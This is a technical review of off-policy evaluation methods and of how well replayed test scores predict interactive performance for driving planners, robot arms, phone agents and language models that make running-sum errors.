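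### Why the variance can grow exponentially

The weights average 1 at any horizon, but they become more and more unequal. In the example, the average squared weight is $0.2\times9+0.8\times0.25=2$. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, show what happens over $T$ steps if the one-step ratios $r_t$ are independent and identically distributed:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\left[w^2\right]=\left(\mathbb{E}_\beta\left[r_1^2\right]\right)^T$$

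With 20 such choices in a row, the average squared weight is $2^{20}$, about a million. It grows slowly only if the two policies are nearly the same. If the old policy chose each option half the time and the new one splits 60 to 40, the average squared weight is 1.04 after one step, 2.2 after 20 and about 50 after 100.

In an extreme case, the old policy makes 20 binary choices at random, while the new policy always makes the same 20. A log has a weight above zero only if all 20 choices match, which happens on average once in $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ logs, and that log then has a weight of 1,048,576. With a million logs, there is a 39% chance that none matches and the estimate is zero. If exactly one matches, the estimate is 0 if that run failed and 1.05 if it succeeded. If the new policy's true success rate is 80%, the evaluator would need about 336 million logs to estimate it with a standard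 error of five percentage points, compared with 64 runs of the new policy itself.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 but introduces some bias. It also adds no information, so if only one log matches, the estimate is that log's score. Testers who use importance weights to estimate rare failure rates in a simulator have an advantage, because they can choose $\beta$ to suit the question.

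### Weighting steps and states

If the score is a sum of rewards $r_t$ for separate steps, a reward cannot depend on decisions made after it. Per-decision importance sampling therefore weights each reward by the ratios up to that step only:

$$\hat V_{\text{step}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid h_k)}{\beta(a_k\mid h_k)}$$

This does not help if the only reward comes at the end, as when the shop scores a case by whether the customer received the right refund.

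A bigger saving is possible when different histories lead to the same state. Suppose the 20 choices are which of two greetings to send to 20 unrelated customers. A million logs contain 20 million greetings, about 10 million of each kind, which is ample for estimating how well either one works. Yet importance sampling over whole runs still uses only the one log in a million where all 20 match. Jiang and Xie use a similar problem, with one state and two actions, to show that the exponential variance can come from the method and not from a lack of data. The remedy is to weight each step by how often the two policies reach that state and action:

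$$\hat V_{\text{state}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\,\frac{d_\pi^t(s_t,a_t)}{d_\beta^t(s_t,a_t)}$$

In the greeting problem, this weight is never more than 2.

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) proves that the state weight is the average of the history weights over all histories that lead to the same state and action. Under some conditions, using state weights instead of history weights reduces the variance from exponential in the horizon to the order of $T^2$. State weights can also increase the variance. In one of the paper's two-step counterexamples, the variance is 0.23 with whole-history weights, 0.27 with per-decision weights and 0.32 with state weights. This can happen because errors at different steps can partly cancel, and changing the weights can reduce this cancellation.

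State weights also require the state to contain everything about the past that affects the future. The ratio depends on the environment, so the evaluator has to learn it from the logs. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill assumed exact ratios, so their counterexamples don't include the error from learning them.

### Fitted value functions and doubly robust estimators

Another approach drops the weights and learns to predict scores. Let $Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected score from now on if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the new policy. It satisfies

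$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+Q_\pi(s',a')\right],\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Fitted-Q evaluation solves this equation by repeated regression. The first round predicts the immediate reward. Each later round predicts the reward plus the previous round's estimate for the next state, using the action that the new policy would take there. The method needs only single steps, so it can combine the first half of one log with the second half of another, even if no log matches the new policy throughout.

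Unlimited data and a model class that contains the right answer would be enough in ordinary regression, but they are not enough when regression is repeated in rounds. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which the estimates diverge despite infinite data, exact regression and a one-parameter class that contains the true $Q_\pi$. Each round's target comes from the previous round's imperfect estimate, so the class must also be able to represent all those intermediate targets, a condition called Bellman completeness. A larger class may violate this condition more than a smaller one, so a bigger neural network isn't a dependable fix.

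Doubly robust estimators start from a value model $\hat Q$ and use importance weights to correct its errors on the logs. For a single decision, each log contributes

$$\hat Q(s,\pi)+\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}\left(r-\hat Q(s,a)\right)$$

where $\hat Q(s,\pi)$ is the model's average prediction over the new policy's actions. If the model is right, the correction averages to zero even with wrong weights. If the weights are right, the correction removes the model's error on average. Over many steps, the corrections again contain products of ratios, and the required amount of data can still grow exponentially.

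The doubly robust estimator, which combines a value model with the old policy's probabilities, is not always more accurate than direct regression, which uses the value model alone. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) tested both on choices among eleven software tools, with the old policy's probabilities logged exactly. In the linear version of the experiment, direct regression had a mean absolute error of 0.0139 and the doubly robust estimator 0.0272.

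### The coverage coefficient

Methods based on states need logs that contain the new policy's states and actions often enough. The measure is the coverage coefficient from the Goldilocks regime, now counted over states and actions together:

$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}$$

Here $d_D$ is the frequency in the logged data, and $C$ is infinite if the new policy reaches a state-action pair absent from the data. Jiang and Xie derive an error bound for a value-based method that grows with $\sqrt{C/n}$, so a coefficient ten times larger requires ten times as much data to keep the same bound. In the greeting problem, $C$ is 2. If asking again about a wrong order makes up 2% of the new agent's steps but 0.01% of the logged ones, $C$ is at least 200.

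| Method | What the logs must cover | What else it needs | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-history weights | Every action the new policy might take after any history it might reach | The old policy's action probabilities | Variance can grow exponentially with the horizon |
| Per-decision weights | The same | The same, plus rewards for separate steps | Late rewards still have large weights |
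| State weights | Every state and action the new policy reaches | A state that summarises the past; model classes that contain the true ratio and the true value function | Error in the learned ratio |
| Fitted value function | Every state and action the new policy reaches | A state that summarises the past; Bellman completeness | Bias of unknown size if the model is wrong |
| Doubly robust | The same as whole-history weights | Correct action probabilities or a correct value model | Products of weights remain |

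The coefficient $C$ applies to one policy at a time. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that logs can be good enough to evaluate a particular policy even if they are too narrow for finding the best one. As in imitation learning, $C$ usually can't be determined from the logs alone, because it depends on which states the new policy would visit.

Theorists have also proposed less demanding definitions of coverage. If the value function is linear in certain features of the situation, the logs need only vary in the directions that matter for those features. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) adds another definition for linear models, so the concept is still changing. The coefficients in these definitions can be finite when $C$ is infinite, but only because the model is assumed to extrapolate correctly. A model trained on wrong orders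 for lawnmowers may or may not predict well for garden hoses, and logs that contain no hoses can't be used to check.

### When more logs cannot help

Suppose a refund case has two states. In the first, the customer has typed an order number. Human staff always read the number back for confirmation, which closes the case with a score of 1. The new agent always skips this step and moves to the second state, where it submits an unconfirmed refund. The order software either accepts unconfirmed refunds, in which case the agent scores 1, or rejects them, in which case it scores 0.

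Staff never reach the second state, so their logs look the same whichever way the software works. Any estimation method would therefore return the same answer in both cases, and in at least one of them it would be wrong by 0.5 or more, however many logs there are. Importance sampling would return 0, because every log has a weight of zero. Dividing by the sum of the weights would mean dividing zero by zero. A fitted value function would return whatever its model predicts for a step that does not appear in the logs.

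If staff had skipped the confirmation in one case out of 10,000, a million logs would contain about 100 such cases, and a single one would settle the question. If the software accepted only some unconfirmed refunds, those 100 cases would give its acceptance rate with a standard error of at most five percentage points, so the million logs would be as useful for this purpose as 100 test runs.

Chen and colleagues note that without such cases, the data can only give bounds. An agent that skipped the confirmation in 10% of cases and otherwise acted like the staff would score between 0.9 and 1. That range may be precise enough for a shop but not for a hospital. Narrower bounds require an assumption from outside the data, for example that similar situations have similar outcomes.

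### The Caltech comparison

By 2021, researchers had many estimators and needed to know which to use. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2021) compared 33 of them in eight environments, from small graphs and grid worlds to the Atari racing game Enduro. They varied the horizon, the randomness of the environment, the amount of data and the difference between the two policies, and obtained the true values by running each new policy 10,000 times.

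No method was consistently the most accurate. The best performer, which switches from a doubly robust estimate to a fitted value function partway through a run, came within 10% of the lowest error in only 30% of conditions. Plain fitted-Q evaluation did so in 23.7%. Direct methods mainly fit models of value or of the environment. In Enduro, where runs last 1,000 steps and rewards are rare, none of them convincingly beat a simple average of the old policy's scores.

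A larger difference between the policies could reduce accuracy more than a longer horizon. Voloshin and colleagues raised the largest possible weight to the same level in two ways. Lengthening the horizon made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while making the policies differ more at each step made them about 100 times less accurate.

Their policies always had some chance of taking any action, so the comparison left out cases like the unconfirmed refund, where no method can succeed. They also observed that practitioners can't properly tune these methods, because tuning requires the true value of the new policy, which is what the methods are meant to estimate.

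### Agents whose state is the whole conversation

State-based methods lose much of their advantage with language-model agents, because the agent's state includes the whole conversation so far. Long conversations are hardly ever identical, and only one sequence of steps can lead to each history. Jiang and Xie point out that the ratio between state frequencies then becomes the product of all the earlier action ratios, which brings back the exponential weights. A value model can still treat similar conversations alike, but its accuracy then depends on whether they are alike in the ways that affect later outcomes.

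In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models*, Liu and colleagues tested five standard estimators on language-model agents that answer questions, shop online and carry out tasks in text-based simulations. They used each estimator to rank versions of an agent that took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their actions at random. The importance weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. On a scale where 1 is the correct order and −1 is the reverse, importance sampling averaged −0.61, the doubly robust estimator −0.15 and fitted-Q evaluation 0.10.

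The paper's own method averaged a rank correlation of 0.82. It learns from the logs how the environment responds, lets the new agent act in this learned simulator and averages the predicted rewards. The evidence for it is weak because five of the six rankings contained only five versions of one agent, and one 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The rank correlations also do not measure how well the method predicts a success rate, which is harder than ranking agents by how randomly they act.

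The poor results for importance sampling also have a caveat, because the true action probabilities weren't available. The logging models always chose their most probable next token, so none of them could have acted differently in the same situation. The weights instead used the probabilities that the models assigned to the text of each action, and that text could differ from what the agent had written. In one household task, the agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." when it was already there. The software didn't find that command among the permitted ones and sent the agent to a cabinet.

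A medical example shows how little data may remain after weighting. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses hospital records to estimate how well a language model would choose treatments. A standard diagnostic is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative. For the unmodified language model, 500 patient records had an effective sample size of 2.1, and one record had 63% of the total weight. For a model fitted to the clinicians' own actions, the effective sample size was still only 2.5, so even imitating the clinicians did not bring the model's policy close enough to theirs. The study also uses fitted-Q and doubly robust estimates, but both rely on the same value model, so agreement between them is weak confirmation.

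Evaluators can keep the weights manageable by evaluating one decision at a time instead of whole conversations. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats each turn as a separate decision about which tool and style to use. It capped the weights at 50, and at most 0.29% of them exceeded the cap. But the conversation before each turn still comes from the old coach, so the estimate leaves out the situations the new coach would create. The study therefore doesn't claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations. Replaying production conversations with a new model has the same limitation.

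### Counting the right steps

A dataset's coverage depends on the policy being evaluated. Ten million steps by the human staff cover the staff's own policy perfectly, with $C=1$, but the shop can't use them to evaluate an agent that skips the confirmation. Anyone who claims that a test set covers real use should therefore name the policy and report, along with the number of steps, the effective sample size or the share of the policy's actions that have no counterpart in the data.

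Developers can plan for this when they collect the logs. Jiang and Xie mention that companies often add a little randomness to one-step systems such as recommenders so that they can later use the logs to evaluate other policies. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) analyse the trade-off between concentrating on high-reward actions, which reduces variance, and covering the actions that a future policy might take. The shop could skip the confirmation at random in 1% of cheap orders and record that probability with each case.

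Choosing actions at random works less well for situations that take several steps to reach. If the wrong order comes up only after three unusual actions, each with a 1% chance, a million conversations will contain about one example. Putting the agent in that situation directly and observing what it does takes far fewer conversations.

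## Comparisons of replayed and interactive test scores

In theory, an agent that gets 99% of recorded steps right could fail at one step of a 100-step run or at more than a third of them. Researchers have studied how misleading replay is in practice by scoring the same systems on both replayed and interactive tests. They usually compare the scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both tests rank the systems in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. When the replay score measures error, lower is better, so a good replay test would have a correlation near −1 with interactive success.

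Results range from close agreement between replayed and interactive test scores to almost complete reversal. The outcome depends largely on how the replay test scores an action and on whether the systems differ only in scale or in their whole design.

### The case for replay

Interactive tests are slow and their results are noisy. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, note that testing one driving model in the CARLA simulator takes hours, and that its score can change by about 5 points out of 100 when only the random seed changes. On a real robot, someone has to watch every attempt and put the objects back afterwards. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested most of the trained models with only ten attempts each, which left their success rates uncertain by about 15 percentage points. The replay test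 for the same models used up to 13,372 recorded frames, took between three minutes and an hour per model, and gave results precise to within a few per cent.

Unlike a replay test, a test on live websites also needs a judge to decide whether the agent succeeded. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used two language models to judge the runs of web agents. One judge counted 19.3% of tasks as successes for the largest agent they had trained and 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The other counted 36.7% and 33.3%, so the judges disagreed about which agent was better.

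Replay also lets driving researchers use real camera images. Most simulators render their images, and a planner (the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path) may do badly in a simulator just because the images don't look like real streets. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark that tests planners on recorded sensor data, received 463 entries from 143 teams in its first competition.

### Two ways to score a recorded drive

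In a replay test for driving, the planner receives the sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and returns the path it would take over the next few seconds. The traditional score is the average displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions $\hat y_t$ and the recorded car's actual positions $y_t$:

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert$$

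Displacement error treats the recorded path as the only right one. If the human driver waited behind a parked van and the planner would safely have gone round it, the planner gets a large error. A path half a metre from the recorded one gets a small error, even if the difference makes the car hit a cyclist. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists route progress, collision avoidance, traffic rules and comfort among the things that displacement error often fails to measure.

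Many recorded scenes are also too easy. In nuScenes, a common driving research dataset, about 75% of the scenes involve little more than driving straight. According to *NAVSIM*, a planner that ignored the cameras and used only the car's own motion achieved state-of-the-art displacement errors.

The NAVSIM benchmark keeps the recorded sensor data but replaces the comparison with a short simulation. The planner commits to a path for four seconds. Software then moves a simple model of the car along that path on a map, while the other road users follow their recorded paths. The composite score for the scene is

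$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

- NC (no collisions) is 0 if the car is at fault in a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner could safely cover.
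- TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car always keeps a minimum time margin from the vehicles around it, and 0 otherwise.
- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration, and changes in acceleration, stay within set limits.

Hitting a pedestrian reduces the whole score to 0. A path that makes 80% of the possible progress and gets full marks for everything else scores 0.92. A car that stays still with a clear road ahead would still score 7/12, or 0.58.

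The benchmark also excludes easy scenes. On the full dataset, a planner that simply holds its speed and direction scores 79%, compared with 91% for human drivers. The benchmark leaves out every scene in which this planner scored above 80%, along with scenes in which the human scored below 80%, which often had faulty labels. On the remaining scenes, the planner scores 22% and the humans 95%.

This is still a replay test, because the planner acts once, from a situation that a human driver reached, and never observes the result. Only the scoring rule and the choice of scenes are different. *NAVSIM* compares both kinds of replay score with interactive runs of 396 scenarios in another simulator, nuPlan, and finds that the composite score matches the interactive results more closely than a displacement-based score does. The comparison favoured the composite score, because that score reimplements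 nuPlan's own interactive score and because the other vehicles still followed their recorded paths in most of the interactive runs.

### Published scores on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Wang and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, using published results for methods that different laboratories had tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive is an interactive benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA, where other vehicles react to the car. A route's driving score is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

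Wang and colleagues found seven methods with both a displacement error and a driving score. UniAD had the lowest error but the second-worst driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had the highest driving score, 65.9, with a larger error than UniAD. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with seven methods, but the seven pairs of values in their paper give −0.14. Even this weaker negative correlation depends on TCP, an older method that is worst on both measures. Without TCP the correlation is +0.37, so larger errors tended to go with better driving among the other six.

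For the composite score, they had eight methods and found a rank correlation of 0.90:

| Method | Composite score | Progress (EP) | Interactive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
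| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

(The driving scores here are higher than those in the displacement comparison because the two use different versions of the Bench2Drive rules.)

UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both comparisons. Displacement error ranks the three in the reverse of their interactive order, while the composite score matches that order. Both replay scores use recorded situations, so a large part of displacement error's failure probably comes from its scoring rule and not from situations missing from the recordings. Three methods are weak evidence for this, but it is consistent with the nuPlan comparison.

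SafeDrive is the main exception. It ranks third on the composite score and fifth in interactive driving, although it scores best of all eight on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to excessive caution. Driving slightly too slowly barely lowers the score over four seconds, but over a whole route the car may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. A very cautious planner may also wait indefinitely for a large enough gap in traffic.

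Two facts in the same paper count against this explanation. The interactive scores in the table come from the version of Bench2Drive that allows more time and reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score. The two methods that overtook SafeDrive, Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, also made less progress on NAVSIM than SafeDrive did. Noise may partly explain the change in ranking. SafeDrive is 7 and 9 points behind them, most of the published scores come from single runs, and changing the random seed can change a score by about 5 points.

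The figure of 0.90 is also uncertain because it comes from only eight methods, and a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The methods vary widely in quality, which raises the correlation. Among the five with the highest composite scores, the rank correlation is 0.60, and developers usually want to choose between strong candidates. Eight methods are also too few to show which parts of the formula matter. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying NC, DAC and EP gives the same 0.90, and so does multiplying only DAC and EP.

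### One model family at many sizes

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), at the self-driving company Waymo, found close agreement between the two kinds of test in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained 84 versions of one model, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of human driving, instead of collecting methods from many laboratories. The models predict how road users will move, one small movement at a time. The replay score is the log loss on held-out drives, where the model always receives the true earlier movements.

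As the computing power used for training, $C$, rose more than a hundredfold, the lowest loss at each budget followed a power law with a constant added:

$$L(C)=a\,C^{b}+L_\infty,\qquad b<0$$

Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor $L_\infty$.

For the interactive test, the researchers briefly retrained the models to drive a car along a given route, then ran them in 30-second simulated scenarios. Some other road users repeated recorded movements, and others were learned models that could react. Every tenth of a second, the planner generated 128 possible paths and chose one to follow until the next update. The number of failed scenarios fell as training compute increased, following a curve of the same form. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of compute is too small to establish a power law, but the downward trend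 is clear.

The design of the interactive test makes agreement more likely. A scenario counts as a failure if the car collides or if it travels much farther or much less far than the human driver did. A planner that drove safely but much faster than the human would fail, so the interactive score, like the replay loss, rewards imitation. The researchers also tuned the models to be about equally assertive, which removes the kind of difference in caution that may have hurt SafeDrive.

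The main reason the two studies can disagree is that Waymo varied only the scale of one design, while the published methods differ in architecture, sensors, training data and objective all at once. The recovery model used earlier for the shop's agents shows what this can do. Suppose that both versions of design A have a 50% chance per step of getting back on course after an error, and both versions of design B have none:

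| System | Error rate in replay | Expected steps off course, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A, small | 4% | 7.3 |
| A, large | 2% | 3.8 |
| B, small | 1% | 37.2 |
| B, large | 0.5% | 21.5 |

Halving the replay error reduces the loss within each design. But both versions of B have lower replay error rates than A and lose far more steps, so replay ranks the designs in the wrong order. A larger version of a model will often recover from errors in much the same way as the smaller one, but there is no reason to expect this of two unrelated designs.

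Wang and colleagues cite Waymo as showing that the relation between replayed and interactive test scores breaks down across architectures. Waymo tested only one architecture, so its experiment provides no evidence for this claim. Waymo does suggest that differences in architecture, size and objective explain why earlier comparisons found little agreement.

### A robot arm that never starts

Cowling's robot study shows both patterns. A low-cost robot arm had to pick up a green ball lying among two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of model (ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5) on 12 to 200 human demonstrations. A second group of Diffusion Policy models was trained on recordings with the idle seconds at the start cut off, making five groups in all. The replay score was the action error, the average difference between the model's joint commands and the demonstrator's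 on 25 held-out demonstrations. The interactive score came from 930 attempts on the real arm by 82 trained models.

Within each group, more demonstrations reduced the action error and raised the success rate. ACT, for example, went from 1 success in 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations to 37 in 40 with 100. The rank correlations between error and success ranged from −0.23 to −0.88, but the number of demonstrations predicted success just as well as the action error did. Among models of one group trained on the same demonstrations, the correlation disappeared. Random variation over ten attempts would hide a small difference in ability, so action error may still have some further value. The Waymo result may have a similar explanation, since two scores that both improve with scale will correlate even if neither can identify the better of two equally large models.

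Across groups, lower action error generally went with lower success. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success over the five groups was +0.90. Diffusion Policy trained on uncut recordings had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. Some of this pattern is an artefact, because errors grow with the time between observation and action, and each model is scored over the number of steps it executes between observations, which is 24 for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT.

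The rest is due to the arm never moving from its resting position, which happened in 96% of the uncut Diffusion Policy's attempts, 47% of SmolVLA's, and none of ACT's or π0.5's. The held-out recordings contain no example of this failure because every human demonstrator eventually moved. They do contain the idle seconds before the demonstrator began, when the correct action is to hold still, so a model that never moves gets all of those frames right. On the real arm, holding still leaves the camera image almost unchanged, so the model holds still again, just as the car keeps braking because it was already braking.

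Cutting the idle seconds from the training recordings raised success from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. The held-out error looked slightly worse afterward, but the two errors are not strictly comparable because the cut and uncut test recordings contain different frames.

SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared more directly because both execute 50 steps at a time. With 200 demonstrations, their action errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. In attempts where the arm moved, the success rates were 71% and 73%. SmolVLA's action error correlated strongly with success once the arm had started (−0.81), but only weakly with how often it started (−0.18). The replay score therefore predicted performance well on the part of the task that the recordings covered.

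Cowling ran the attempts in a dimmer room than the one in the recordings. The uncut Diffusion Policy models started in 2 of 50 attempts in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light. Part of the gap therefore comes from an ordinary change in the environment, which would also have made a held-out test of a single-step model unreliable. The study covers one task and one arm in one laboratory.

It also shows that the choice of replay score matters for robots, as it does for cars. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn to remove noise added to demonstrations. Their loss measures how well they do this at every noise level, but the robot uses only the finished action. During training, the models' held-out loss rose to between two and about five times its first recorded value, while their action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. A developer who stopped training when held-out loss was lowest, as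 is standard advice, would have kept the first saved version, whose action error was up to 41% higher than the final version's.

### When several actions are right

In the robot study, replay missed a failure. For agents that use phones and websites, replay can also count successes as failures, because a test that accepts only the recorded action marks every other valid action wrong.

Yang and colleagues prove a bound that relates the share of matched steps to the share of completed tasks. Let $M$ be the probability that the agent chooses the recorded action, averaged over the recorded situations, and let $\eta$ be the average probability that it chooses a different but valid action. The replay test measures $M$ but not $\eta$. The agent's true error rate in the recorded situations is $1-M-\eta$.

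Assume that a run can fail only if the agent takes at least one invalid action. Let $C$ now be the coverage coefficient over situations, with the agent's frequencies counted separately at each step. The probability of an invalid action at one step is then at most $C(1-M-\eta)$. Adding this up over $T$ steps gives

$$\Pr(\text{success})\ge 1-T\,C\,(1-M-\eta)$$

Two agents could both match 60% of the recorded steps in a ten-step task with $C=2$. If one agent chooses another valid action on 39% of steps, its error rate is 1% and the bound guarantees success in at least 80% of runs. If the other does so on only 20% of steps, its error rate is 20% and the bound guarantees nothing. For a single-step question with one right answer, $T$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0. If the questions also come from the population in use, $C$ is 1 and accuracy equals the success rate.

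The bound is too loose to predict a success rate. It counts every invalid action as a failed task, even though a phone user can usually press the back button. If the state includes the whole history, each state can also occur at only one step, so $C$ is at least 10 on a ten-step task even when the agent behaves exactly like the person in the recording. The bound is more useful for identifying what must stay the same across agents. Replay scores can rank agents reliably if $C$ and $\eta$ are similar for all of them.

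These conditions hold only partly in the experiments. Yang and colleagues report two scores for 17 systems: the share of steps matched in AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks, and the share of tasks completed in AndroidWorld, where the agent operates a working phone system for up to 20 steps. Before testing, they corrected AndroidControl, in which roughly 20% of the recorded actions had the wrong type or screen position. The rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.79. Some systems with nearly the same replay score still did very differently:

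| System | Recorded steps matched | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a second model to locate buttons | 57.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1, with the same second model | 57.5% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.5% | 32.2% |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 25.2% |

One possible reason is a difference in $\eta$. GUI-Libra's training data came partly from AndroidControl, so the model may have learned which of several valid actions the people recorded in that dataset prefer. GPT-4o may have chosen other valid actions more often and received no credit for them. The two tests also use different tasks, so not all of the difference comes from interaction.

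Replayed scores can also fall when a change in training improves live performance. In one experiment on a small model, Yang and colleagues added training examples without written reasoning and gave more weight to the words that specify the action. The share of matched steps fell slightly, from 45.7% to 44.5%, while the share of completed live tasks rose from 5.2% to 13.0%.

The bound suggests that developers can keep replay scores meaningful by limiting how far a model moves from its starting point. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises and receives rewards, they can do this with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's choices diverge from those of the original model. Yang and colleagues trained models with and without the penalty, rewarding them for matching recorded steps, and tested versions saved during training. Without the penalty, the reward kept rising while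 both the replay score and the live score got worse. The linear correlation between replay and live scores was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. The published p-values imply about 14 saved versions in each group. With so few, the difference between the correlations could be due to chance, and successive versions of one model are not independent.

Test designers can also make $\eta$ smaller by accepting several actions at each recorded step. On one such test for desktop software, step scores and live success were related by a power law across several agents when live runs were limited to 15 steps. A low limit favours agreement between the two measures because replay does not measure recovery from mistakes, and short runs leave agents little time to recover.

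### Conditions for an informative replay score

Replay is most trustworthy for comparing versions of one design that differ only in scale. Even then, the scoring rule has to accept any good action and reject dangerous ones, and the recordings have to include the situations in which the systems tend to fail. Changing the architecture, the training objective or the way the demonstrations were cut can alter how a system fails, so past agreement between replayed and interactive scores is then weak evidence that they will agree again.

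Confirming the agreement would take more systems than these studies tested. With 50 methods instead of eight, a correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% interval from about 0.83 to 0.94. Both tests would also need to use the same systems, and systems can differ even when they share a model. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, adding a module that summarises each step raised the live success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B from 30.4% to 39.1%, with the model itself unchanged. If one laboratory tests the model alone on recordings and another tests it live with such a module, part of the difference between their scores will be due to the module.

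A replay score that can't rank systems still has uses. Cowling recommends action error for deciding when to stop training, and for catching broken training runs and faulty data, which show up as outliers. Developers can also build a replay test for a failure they already know about. To detect an arm that never starts, Cowling proposes showing each model the opening frames of a demonstration and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within the first second. Nobody has yet checked whether this predicts how often the real arm starts. The test also depended on someone first seeing the arm fail to move, although with a failure rate of 96%, a few attempts on the real robot were enough to reveal the problem.

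## Experiments that change what the model has already said or done

An experimenter can isolate the effect of a model's own mistakes by editing only the history before the scored step, while keeping the model, the task and that step the same. In the notation used for the refund agent, this means changing $h_t$ and measuring the effect on errors at step $t$.

### A running sum with planted mistakes

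*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which every step is easy. The model receives a list that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn it gets one word, adds that word's number to a running total and reports the new total. In the main experiment, models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got nearly every first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

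A constant error rate could produce that result, as in the $p^t$ model, but the accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore counts only once, and the decline means models made new mistakes more often.

A model's accuracy could fall during a conversation because the conversation gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are right, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 comes from length. The length at turn 100 is the same whatever the share of wrong answers, so any further drop when some are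 wrong comes from the mistakes.

Both the length of the history and its share of wrong answers affected accuracy. The effect of length shrank as models got larger, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. A model becomes more likely to make a mistake when its context contains its own earlier mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Replay evaluation always supplies an error-free history, so it would give these models a near-perfect score at turn 100.

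One possible explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with another error. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context improved accuracy, and shorter windows helped more. This suits the running sum, where the model needs only its last total, but many tasks depend on information from earlier turns.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. These models were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the experiment does not show whether the training or the deletion removed the effect.

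Prompting Gemma3, an ordinary model, to think step by step did not remove the effect. That result is less certain because a planted wrong answer needs wrong reasoning to go with it, which the researchers had to generate with a program. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks soon filled its context window.

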